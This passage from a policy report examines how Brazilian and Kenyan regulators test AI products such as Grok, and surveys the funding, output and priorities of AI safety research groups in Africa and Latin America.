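But the agencies could reject X's answer with confidence because their own staff had tried the tool again. Otherwise, they would have had X's word against that of a few journalists. So even the best example of shifting the burden of proof included some testing, although very little.

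Checking whether a fix has worked takes more than ANPD reported doing. A single success proves that a safeguard can fail, while a single refusal proves almost nothing. If a tester makes a number of independent requests and the tool refuses them all, a common rule of thumb gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of requests

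Thirty refusals in a row are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 10%, and 300 in a row with a rate as high as 1%. At three minutes each, 300 requests take one person about two days. Even a 1% failure rate would let through 1,000 images a day if users made 100,000 attempts a day, and determined users find tricks that inspectors don't think of. Still, an agency with over 200 people can spare two days of one person's time each month, and regular testing might have caught the problems that journalists reported in June.

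X's monthly reports can't replace outside sampling, which is the only way to show how much X misses. If X removes 5,000 images in a month, those could be half of the images it should have removed or a tenth. The number could also rise because detection improved or because Grok got worse. Senacon was still right to ask for detection counts and response times.

Complaints also work only for harm that people can see. Diniz and Redondo cite 16 cases of sexual deepfakes made in Brazilian schools, with at least 72 victims, who knew what had happened to them. A patient who gets bad advice through a clinic's software usually doesn't know it. Penda's own audit found no unsafe advice, but the later review by Kenyan doctors did. The sceptics are right about this kind of harm, since a regulator that relied on complaints and the company's audit would have concluded that the tool was safe.

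Foreign tests help with some risks more than others. Kenya can reasonably rely on Britain's results on whether a model can write hacking code, since that depends little on where its users live. But local conditions do affect whether a model refuses a fraud request in Swahili, and a Kenyan regulator can't act on the joint exercises' anonymous scores. In the Grok case, foreign regulators supplied political cover and extra pressure, but ANPD still had to find its own evidence.

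A large market also makes it easier for regulators to shift the burden of proof onto companies. About 50 million Brazilians use generative AI, and OpenAI counts Brazil as its third-largest source of ChatGPT users. Companies know that Brazil is willing to block a service, because in 2024 a Supreme Court judge blocked X across the country for more than five weeks, until it paid its fines and appointed a legal representative. Kenyans are very keen users, but Kenya brings in much less revenue, and a fine of under $40,000 would not worry a large AI company. Kenya's strongest tool is ordering a company to stop, as it did with Worldcoin, but such an order would also hurt the Kenyans who rely on the service.

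Both regulators lack the few people they need to test products, read companies' evidence critically and repeat these checks every month. Brazil has most of the authority it needs for harms involving personal data, and can hire them from its new intake. Kenya could give the Data Protection Commissioner two or three testers now, without waiting for the bill, the policy or the institute. They could start with the public Swahili prompts from the second joint exercise.

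## Safety research groups in Africa and Latin America

If Kenya or Brazil hired more testers, some would probably come from the small research groups that teach AI safety in the two regions. Most of these groups are under five years old, and most of those whose funding sources are known depend on grants from abroad. They mainly train people and write about policy. They disagree about what safety research should cover. Some worry most about catastrophes involving the most powerful models, others about everyday harm from AI already in use.

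### The groups and who pays them

The ILINA Program introduces students and recent graduates from across Africa to research on global catastrophic risks. It began in 2022 and holds seminars in Nairobi and online. Its coordinator is Cecil Abungu, a law graduate of Strathmore University in Nairobi and now a doctoral student at Cambridge, according to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*. In its call for applicants, ILINA Program (2024) offered fellows a 12-week seminar, about three months of project work with a mentor, and $3,500 each.

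Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a major donor to AI safety, later gave a much larger sum. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $369,000 for ILINA's general support, including $210,000 awarded earlier as an advance. The $369,000 was 1.1% of the $34.3 million in that round. The money goes through an American charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, and the announcement sets no period for spending it. ILINA also wants to pay junior fellows $12,000, in line with similar fellowships elsewhere. Its public appeal for this money on Manifund, *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, was $79,950 short of its goal in November 2026.

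The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security opened at the University of Cape Town (UCT) on 28 September 2025, according to UCT News' *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*. The university runs it with the Global Center on AI Governance, a 13-person research organisation. Britain and Canada pay for it through AI for Development, which also funds the Cape Town research cluster. The hub is the programme's twelfth laboratory in sub-Saharan Africa and the first devoted to policy and governance, according to IDRC, Canada's development research agency.

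The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) mentions a "multi-year grant" for the Hub but gives no amount. The best available comparison is a laboratory that received C$1.98 million (about US$1.4 million) for four years under the same programme, according to IDRC's *Lab for the Ethics, Policy and Scaling of Responsible AI (LEPSAI)*. The Hub's grant is probably shorter, since one of its fellowships runs from 2026 to 2028 and the whole programme ends in March 2029, according to FCDO's *AI for Development* (2025).

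The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI launched at India's AI Impact Summit on 20 February 2026. Its five founders are Digital Futures Lab and the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras (both in India), the International Innovation Corps, the Global Center on AI Governance, and ITS Rio, the institute that had proposed a Brazilian safety body. Five of the network's 15 current members work mainly in Africa or Latin America. It has announced five projects but no budget showing how it will pay for them.

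Carreras con Impacto ("careers with impact") teaches Latin American students about catastrophic risks. In August 2024 it reported 1,449 applications for its online courses. It accepted 351 people, and 67% of them finished. Students then proposed 62 projects, and the organisation chose ten for 14 weeks of mentoring. *Carreras con Impacto Mentorship Program and Online Courses*, published by the American funder Open Philanthropy, records a grant of $189,000 from Open Philanthropy but does not give its date or duration. In August 2024 the organisation was looking for money to run the next year's programmes.

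More technical work happened at a three-month fellowship that AI Safety South Africa ran in Cape Town until April 2026. Its ten fellows studied cooperative AI, or how AI agents and people can work together without harmful conflict. The fellowship was funded by the Cooperative AI Foundation and two other funds, one of which also supported ILINA. Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* lists a cost of $20,500 per fellow, or about $205,000 for all ten.

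| Group | Started | People | Known money | Who pays | Length of funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILINA Program | 2022 | Annual fellows, number unknown | $369,000 in 2025 | Jaan Tallinn | Unknown |
| African Hub | September 2025 | 20 student places planned | Unknown; a similar laboratory got $1.4 million | Britain and Canada | About three years |
| Global South Network | February 2026 | 15 organisations | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
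| Carreras con Impacto | By 2024 | 351 students, ten mentored projects | $189,000 | Open Philanthropy | Unknown |
| Cape Town fellowship | Early 2026 | Ten fellows | About $205,000 | Cooperative AI Foundation and others | Three months |

Even if the Hub received $1.4 million, the known funding in the table totals only about $2.2 million, less than 2% of Britain's initial funding for its own testing team.

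Other groups have almost no funding. Kyalo, in *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)*, describes a volunteer group that trained 40 people from six countries in 2025, of whom 22 finished. The group asked for $5,000 and had raised nothing with 29 days left in its fundraising campaign. According to Manifund's *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)*, the volunteers wanted to give small grants to learners whose projects had stalled. In Mexico, *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* (Montalvo, Valdivia and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI Safety México ran two sites of an international safety hackathon in 2026.

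### What the groups produce

Most of the work is training and policy analysis. The Global Center on AI Governance produced more than 45 publications and gave over 70 talks in a year, and its free online course drew over 1,000 registrations. The ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* sets four specific research questions. Three concern law or government, and the fourth is about how to stop people using AI for biological attacks. Two of the three AI projects at Carreras con Impacto were about policy. One compared Latin American and European protection of biometric data, and the other assessed a US program for giving researchers computing power.

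In the remaining project, which was technical, Fernando Avalos studied dictionary learning, a method that breaks a language model's internal activity into patterns a person may be able to name. The plan was to replicate earlier work, but the published title refers to a partial replication using an open-source sparse autoencoder, the tool that finds the patterns. If Avalos used an already trained autoencoder, the project needed much less computing power than training a new one would have.

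Two of the Cape Town fellows made Habermolt, a tool for studying whether AI agents can represent people's views fairly in a discussion. Another, Omer Abead, wrote a benchmark that tests whether agents share private information only when appropriate. Compute made up only 2% of the fellowship's budget, or about $410 per fellow. That would rent an H100 for about 155 hours at the $2.65 an hour that Spheron charged in late 2026, or for 30 hours at the African price of May 2026. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that the American cloud company Lambda donated GPU time, so the fellows may have had more compute than this budget could buy.

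The groups may need more compute than these small amounts suggest. Researchers without GPUs may never propose experiments that need them, so their budgets would look modest even if they were badly short of chips. The Cape Town cluster will be a useful test. If safety researchers there soon ask for more hours than they can get, the shortage was holding them back.

The Hub and the network both plan more testing. The Hub's plans include simple disinformation detectors in African languages and ways to red-team AI systems trained in Africa, which means attacking them to find weaknesses, according to UCT AI Initiative's *Research & Innovation Focus*. UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* lists places for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student. Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab presented the network's five projects at its launch, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Towards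 a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). Three involve evaluation: multilingual benchmarks, methods for measuring effects on jobs, and tests of health information tools. The other two are a classification of gender-related harms and guidance for governments buying AI. By this count the network has the most technical agenda of the policy groups, though it had only just started work.

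So far, the most substantial tests of AI systems in the two regions have come from people who don't mainly call themselves safety researchers. Kenyan doctors checked the advice from Penda's tool, and Masakhane's translators put an English test of common misconceptions into African languages for *Uhura*. Their work deserves a larger share of safety funding than one would expect from their job titles.

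### How donors shape the work

The donors seem to influence the groups mainly by choosing which ones to support. Tallinn's grant to ILINA is for general support, so ILINA can decide how to spend it. ILINA's 2024 call covered animal welfare and pandemics as well as AI, but its 2025 research list covers only AI governance and concentrates on catastrophic and existential risk, which matches Tallinn's interests. ILINA's staff already held similar views before the grant, so the change could have happened without a request from Tallinn.

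British and Canadian development funding has led to a different agenda at the Hub. The British foreign ministry (FCDO, 2025) expected the Hub to produce open-access research, training, and tools for detecting risks in several African languages. The first large project, now under way, collects accounts of AI-related harm to women through meetings with community organisations. According to AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025), the Hub aims to make African priorities central to the global safety debate.

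Donors sometimes take part in the research they fund. An IDRC staff member co-wrote the main African paper on AI safety, which has 25 authors and appeared in August 2025. IDRC-funded researchers led the paper, and the Hub that IDRC co-funds opened the following month. The collaboration probably improved the paper's chances of leading to something practical, but it also makes the paper a poor guide to what Africans would have proposed without IDRC.

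Company funding raises harder questions about conflicts of interest. The Global Center on AI Governance worked with Google on training for African data protection authorities and on a white paper about cloud policy. Google sells cloud services in Africa, and those authorities may one day investigate it. The centre also worked with Meta on aligning AI governance across Africa, the Middle East and Türkiye. None of this shows that either company changed a conclusion, but regulators reading the cloud paper should know that Google helped to produce it.

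Donors and opportunities can also lead researchers to work on foreign rules. ORCG, a Spanish-language observatory of global catastrophic risks, spent part of 2024 on the European Union's AI Act and helped draft the code of practice for general-purpose models. This work has some relevance to the region because Europe's rules may affect the models that Latin Americans use, but it doesn't help a regulator in Lima test a product under Peruvian law.

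### Where the trained people go

The groups publish encouraging examples but few numbers. ILINA's alumni have joined programmes including the AI Futures Fellowship and the research fellowship at GovAI, a British research centre. ILINA lists the programmes but not how many alumni joined each, so readers can't tell whether these placements are typical.

Carreras con Impacto reports that two of its three AI mentees went on to co-found the AI Safety Initiative Colombia, and one of them also joined a technical course. Of all its mentees, 72.7% said they would not have done their project without the programme, and 63.6% said they would not otherwise have learned about global catastrophic risks or how to compare causes. The programme had ten projects, so these percentages probably represent eight and seven of 11 people. The respondents had just received free mentoring, and their answers concern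 what they learned, not the jobs they took.

Some researchers continue to work on Africa after leaving it. Abungu coordinates ILINA while studying at Cambridge, and five of the African paper's 25 authors listed an affiliation outside Africa. Their work can influence what international bodies discuss, but it doesn't give Kenya's data protection office another tester. A training programme in Nairobi that mainly supplied researchers to Britain would leave Kenya's government as short of staff as before.

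Each group could measure this by recording where its fellows work one, two and five years after their fellowships, including those who left the field. A table of 30 names would take a few days a year to maintain. It would also show whether people leave because they prefer foreign institutions or because they cannot find a local job.

### What should safety cover?

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 26.8% of the African states it measured had taken any concrete action on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. It proposes protecting the human rights of the people most exposed to harm, founding an African AI safety institute, teaching the public about AI, creating an early-warning system with benchmarks for at least 25 African languages, and holding a yearly African Union forum.

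Segun and colleagues argue that the same technology can do more damage where institutions are weak. Activists in Uganda objected to police use of facial recognition, which the police said had helped them catch more than 836 suspects. In Ethiopia, deepfakes and generated hate speech worsened ethnic conflict during the Tigray war. Some of the paper's examples, such as a request by Nigeria's government for the power to delete tweets, have little to do with AI, but the general argument doesn't depend on them.

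Liz Orembo, who works at Research ICT Africa and helps to draft Kenya's AI policy, separates model risks from deployment risks in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026). Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceiving people or helping with a cyberattack. Deployment risks arise when an institution uses a system on people, for example when credit-scoring software shuts out informal workers.

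Orembo's most persuasive point is that safety rules take working institutions for granted. A company's report on its model's failures leads to change only if a regulator reads it, a journalist writes about it or a court can act on it. Where none of these works well, publishing the report changes nothing. A model can therefore pass all the frontier tests and still be dangerous in a new place. Orembo cites a United Nations scientific panel that found machine translation turning "antibiotics" into "insecticides". Testing whether a model can help build a weapon would not reveal that error.

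It's less clear that AI safety institutes should handle all of this. Credit-scoring software is often a fairly simple statistical program, and a data protection or consumer agency already has the right kind of authority over it. Kenya's agency could demand a lender's records without knowing anything about frontier models. The international agenda is also broader than the title of Orembo's article suggests, since the network's joint exercises tested privacy and fraud in Swahili, though they did not test credit scoring or medical translation.

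The opposing argument is that the most severe AI risks would affect poorer countries too. If someone used AI to create a dangerous pathogen, the disease would reach Lagos and Lima wherever the model was trained, and countries with few hospital beds would probably suffer most. The harm from a system that escaped human control would also cross borders. A later court ruling could not undo either disaster, and a country that had concentrated on local chatbots would have had no say in preventing it. Abungu and four co-authors argued in a 2024 paper that poorer countries should take highly capable AI seriously. Segun and colleagues cite it to support their claim that the risks may be more severe in Africa.

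Abungu also co-wrote the African paper, so the two sides overlap. The disagreement is about priorities, and it depends partly on how much a small group can influence each kind of risk. Suppose there is a 1 in 200 chance each year of an AI-assisted pandemic that would kill 1% of Africa's 1.5 billion people. The expected toll is 75,000 deaths a year, far more than most translation errors could cause. But if a $200,000 project lowers that chance by one part in 10,000, it would save about eight lives a year in Africa on average. Fixing a dangerous fault in software used by a million patients might save as many. These numbers are invented, and changing any of them by a factor of ten would change which project saves more lives.

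People who favour work on frontier risk can reply that it has more influence than it seems to, because few people study what poorer governments can do about that risk. ILINA's list includes the question of which levers those governments have over AI development. Control of minerals, markets or votes in international bodies might give them some influence, and a good lawyer could write a paper on this without a GPU cluster. People who favour local work can also argue that their area is neglected, since hardly anyone tests the medical advice models give in Hausa, while hundreds of researchers abroad test whether models can write malware.

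At present, the shortage of money mostly doesn't force a choice between the two kinds of work, because different donors pay for each. Development agencies would be unlikely to move the Hub's grant to research on existential risk, and Tallinn did not give ILINA money that would otherwise have gone to credit scoring. The Fund's advisers did not split neatly between the two either, because those on its "fairness" track recommended $79,000 of ILINA's $369,000. The two kinds of work also share methods, since a test of whether a chatbot refuses requests for weapon instructions in Swahili measures both a dangerous capability and a language failure.

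Staff time is harder to share. If Kenya's proposed safety institute starts with four people, they can't assess hacking tools, hospital software and lenders in the same month. They should probably leave most tests of dangerous capabilities to richer countries and spend their time mainly on languages and local uses that no foreign institute will test. Spending a few days a month reviewing foreign test results would still be worthwhile, so that someone in Nairobi knows when they are cause for concern.

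### What the Partnership on AI found

Auditors, universities and civil society groups, as well as government institutes, can check AI systems independently. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by large technology companies in 2016, uses the term "AI assurance" for assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy and telling others the result. In February 2026 it published Talita Dias's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, which draws on interviews with 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa. The paper groups the obstacles to assurance under diversity, capacity, and law and politics.

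Because countries differ, a test from one may miss the main problem in another. A widely used American bias test covers race, age and religion but not caste, so Indian researchers had to adapt it. Before running any experiments, they checked the question templates by hand, had people judge whether each suited India, translated them into seven languages, checked the translations and created new measures. This is the best evidence in Dias's report that adapting a test mainly takes people's time.

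Many of the practitioners nevertheless named lack of compute as a major obstacle. Dias adds that API access to closed models can cost thousands of dollars, which fits the roughly $2,500 per model that the *AfroBench* team paid. A group like the volunteers in East Africa can't afford that, though the obstacle in this case is a lack of money rather than chips.

Legal and political obstacles to independent testing include weak regulation, few commercial reasons to pay for it, and fear of diplomatic backlash. A small country may worry that publishing damaging test results for an American or Chinese model would hurt its trade or aid, which would make it less willing to test even if it had the staff.

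Dias recommends that governments first decide which risks matter in their country, then choose suitable tools, build skills and funding, set criteria, and cooperate with other countries. She also suggests starting with high-impact uses and with cheaper checks of how an organisation manages its AI. This is good advice for a ministry that can spare only two officials. They could ask every supplier of hospital software who tested it, in which languages and on what version, and they would learn a lot from finding out which suppliers couldn't answer. But an organisation with excellent paperwork can still have a dangerous product, so officials should use these checks to decide where to test, not as a substitute for testing.

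### How to spend a small grant

Suppose a donor has $200,000. The table uses prices from the projects above and from earlier sections.

| Use | What $200,000 buys |
|---|---|
| GPU rental at the African price of May 2026 | About 14,800 hours, or fewer than two H100s for a year |
| Three-month fellowships like Cape Town's | Nearly ten |
| ILINA stipends at $12,000 | 16, with no money for staff or travel |
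| One tester at R$250,000 (about $48,000) a year | About four years |
| A laboratory with the budget of the one IDRC funds | Just under seven months |

Compute looks like the weakest choice for a donor funding these groups, unless the donor already has a team that needs it to run its experiments. The public programme is also spending much more on compute. IDRC's *Africa Compute Initiative* has C$8.4 million for three years, over four times the four-year budget of the comparable policy laboratory.

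The evidence for fellowships is better. The Cape Town programme accepted around one applicant in 100, so there is clearly demand, and its fellows produced research within three months under mentors from Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere. Only three of the fellows' eight home countries were in Africa or Latin America, so the programme did less for the two regions than you would expect from its location. It let people work with leading researchers without moving abroad, which helps those who can't get a visa.

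A local donor may need to spend very little to send a researcher to a foreign laboratory, because the host often pays the salary. A few thousand dollars for travel, visas or a month's rent could be enough to let someone accept an offer. The researcher might not come back, but a donor could reduce that risk by promising a one-year job on their return, which would be worth more to them than another certificate.

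In theory, a regional institute is the strongest option, because few of Africa's 54 countries can afford their own testers. Orembo wants the African Union to host an institute that would pool expertise, and Segun and colleagues also propose a continental one. But $200,000 would barely be enough to open it. Such plans can also move slowly, as the $60 billion Africa AI Fund shows, and an African Union institute could not demand a company's records unless member states gave it that power.

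Permanent salaries seem the best use of the money, although nobody has compared the options directly. Courses already attract far more people than they can take, but graduates struggle to continue afterwards, as the stalled projects in East Africa show. Two testers for 18 months would cost about $144,000 at the Brazilian rate. Another $47,000 would pay to run a benchmark the size of *IrokoBench* on 18 new models, including their long reasoning. The Hub could employ the testers now and lend them to regulators in several countries. This would also show whether governments would use a regional institute.
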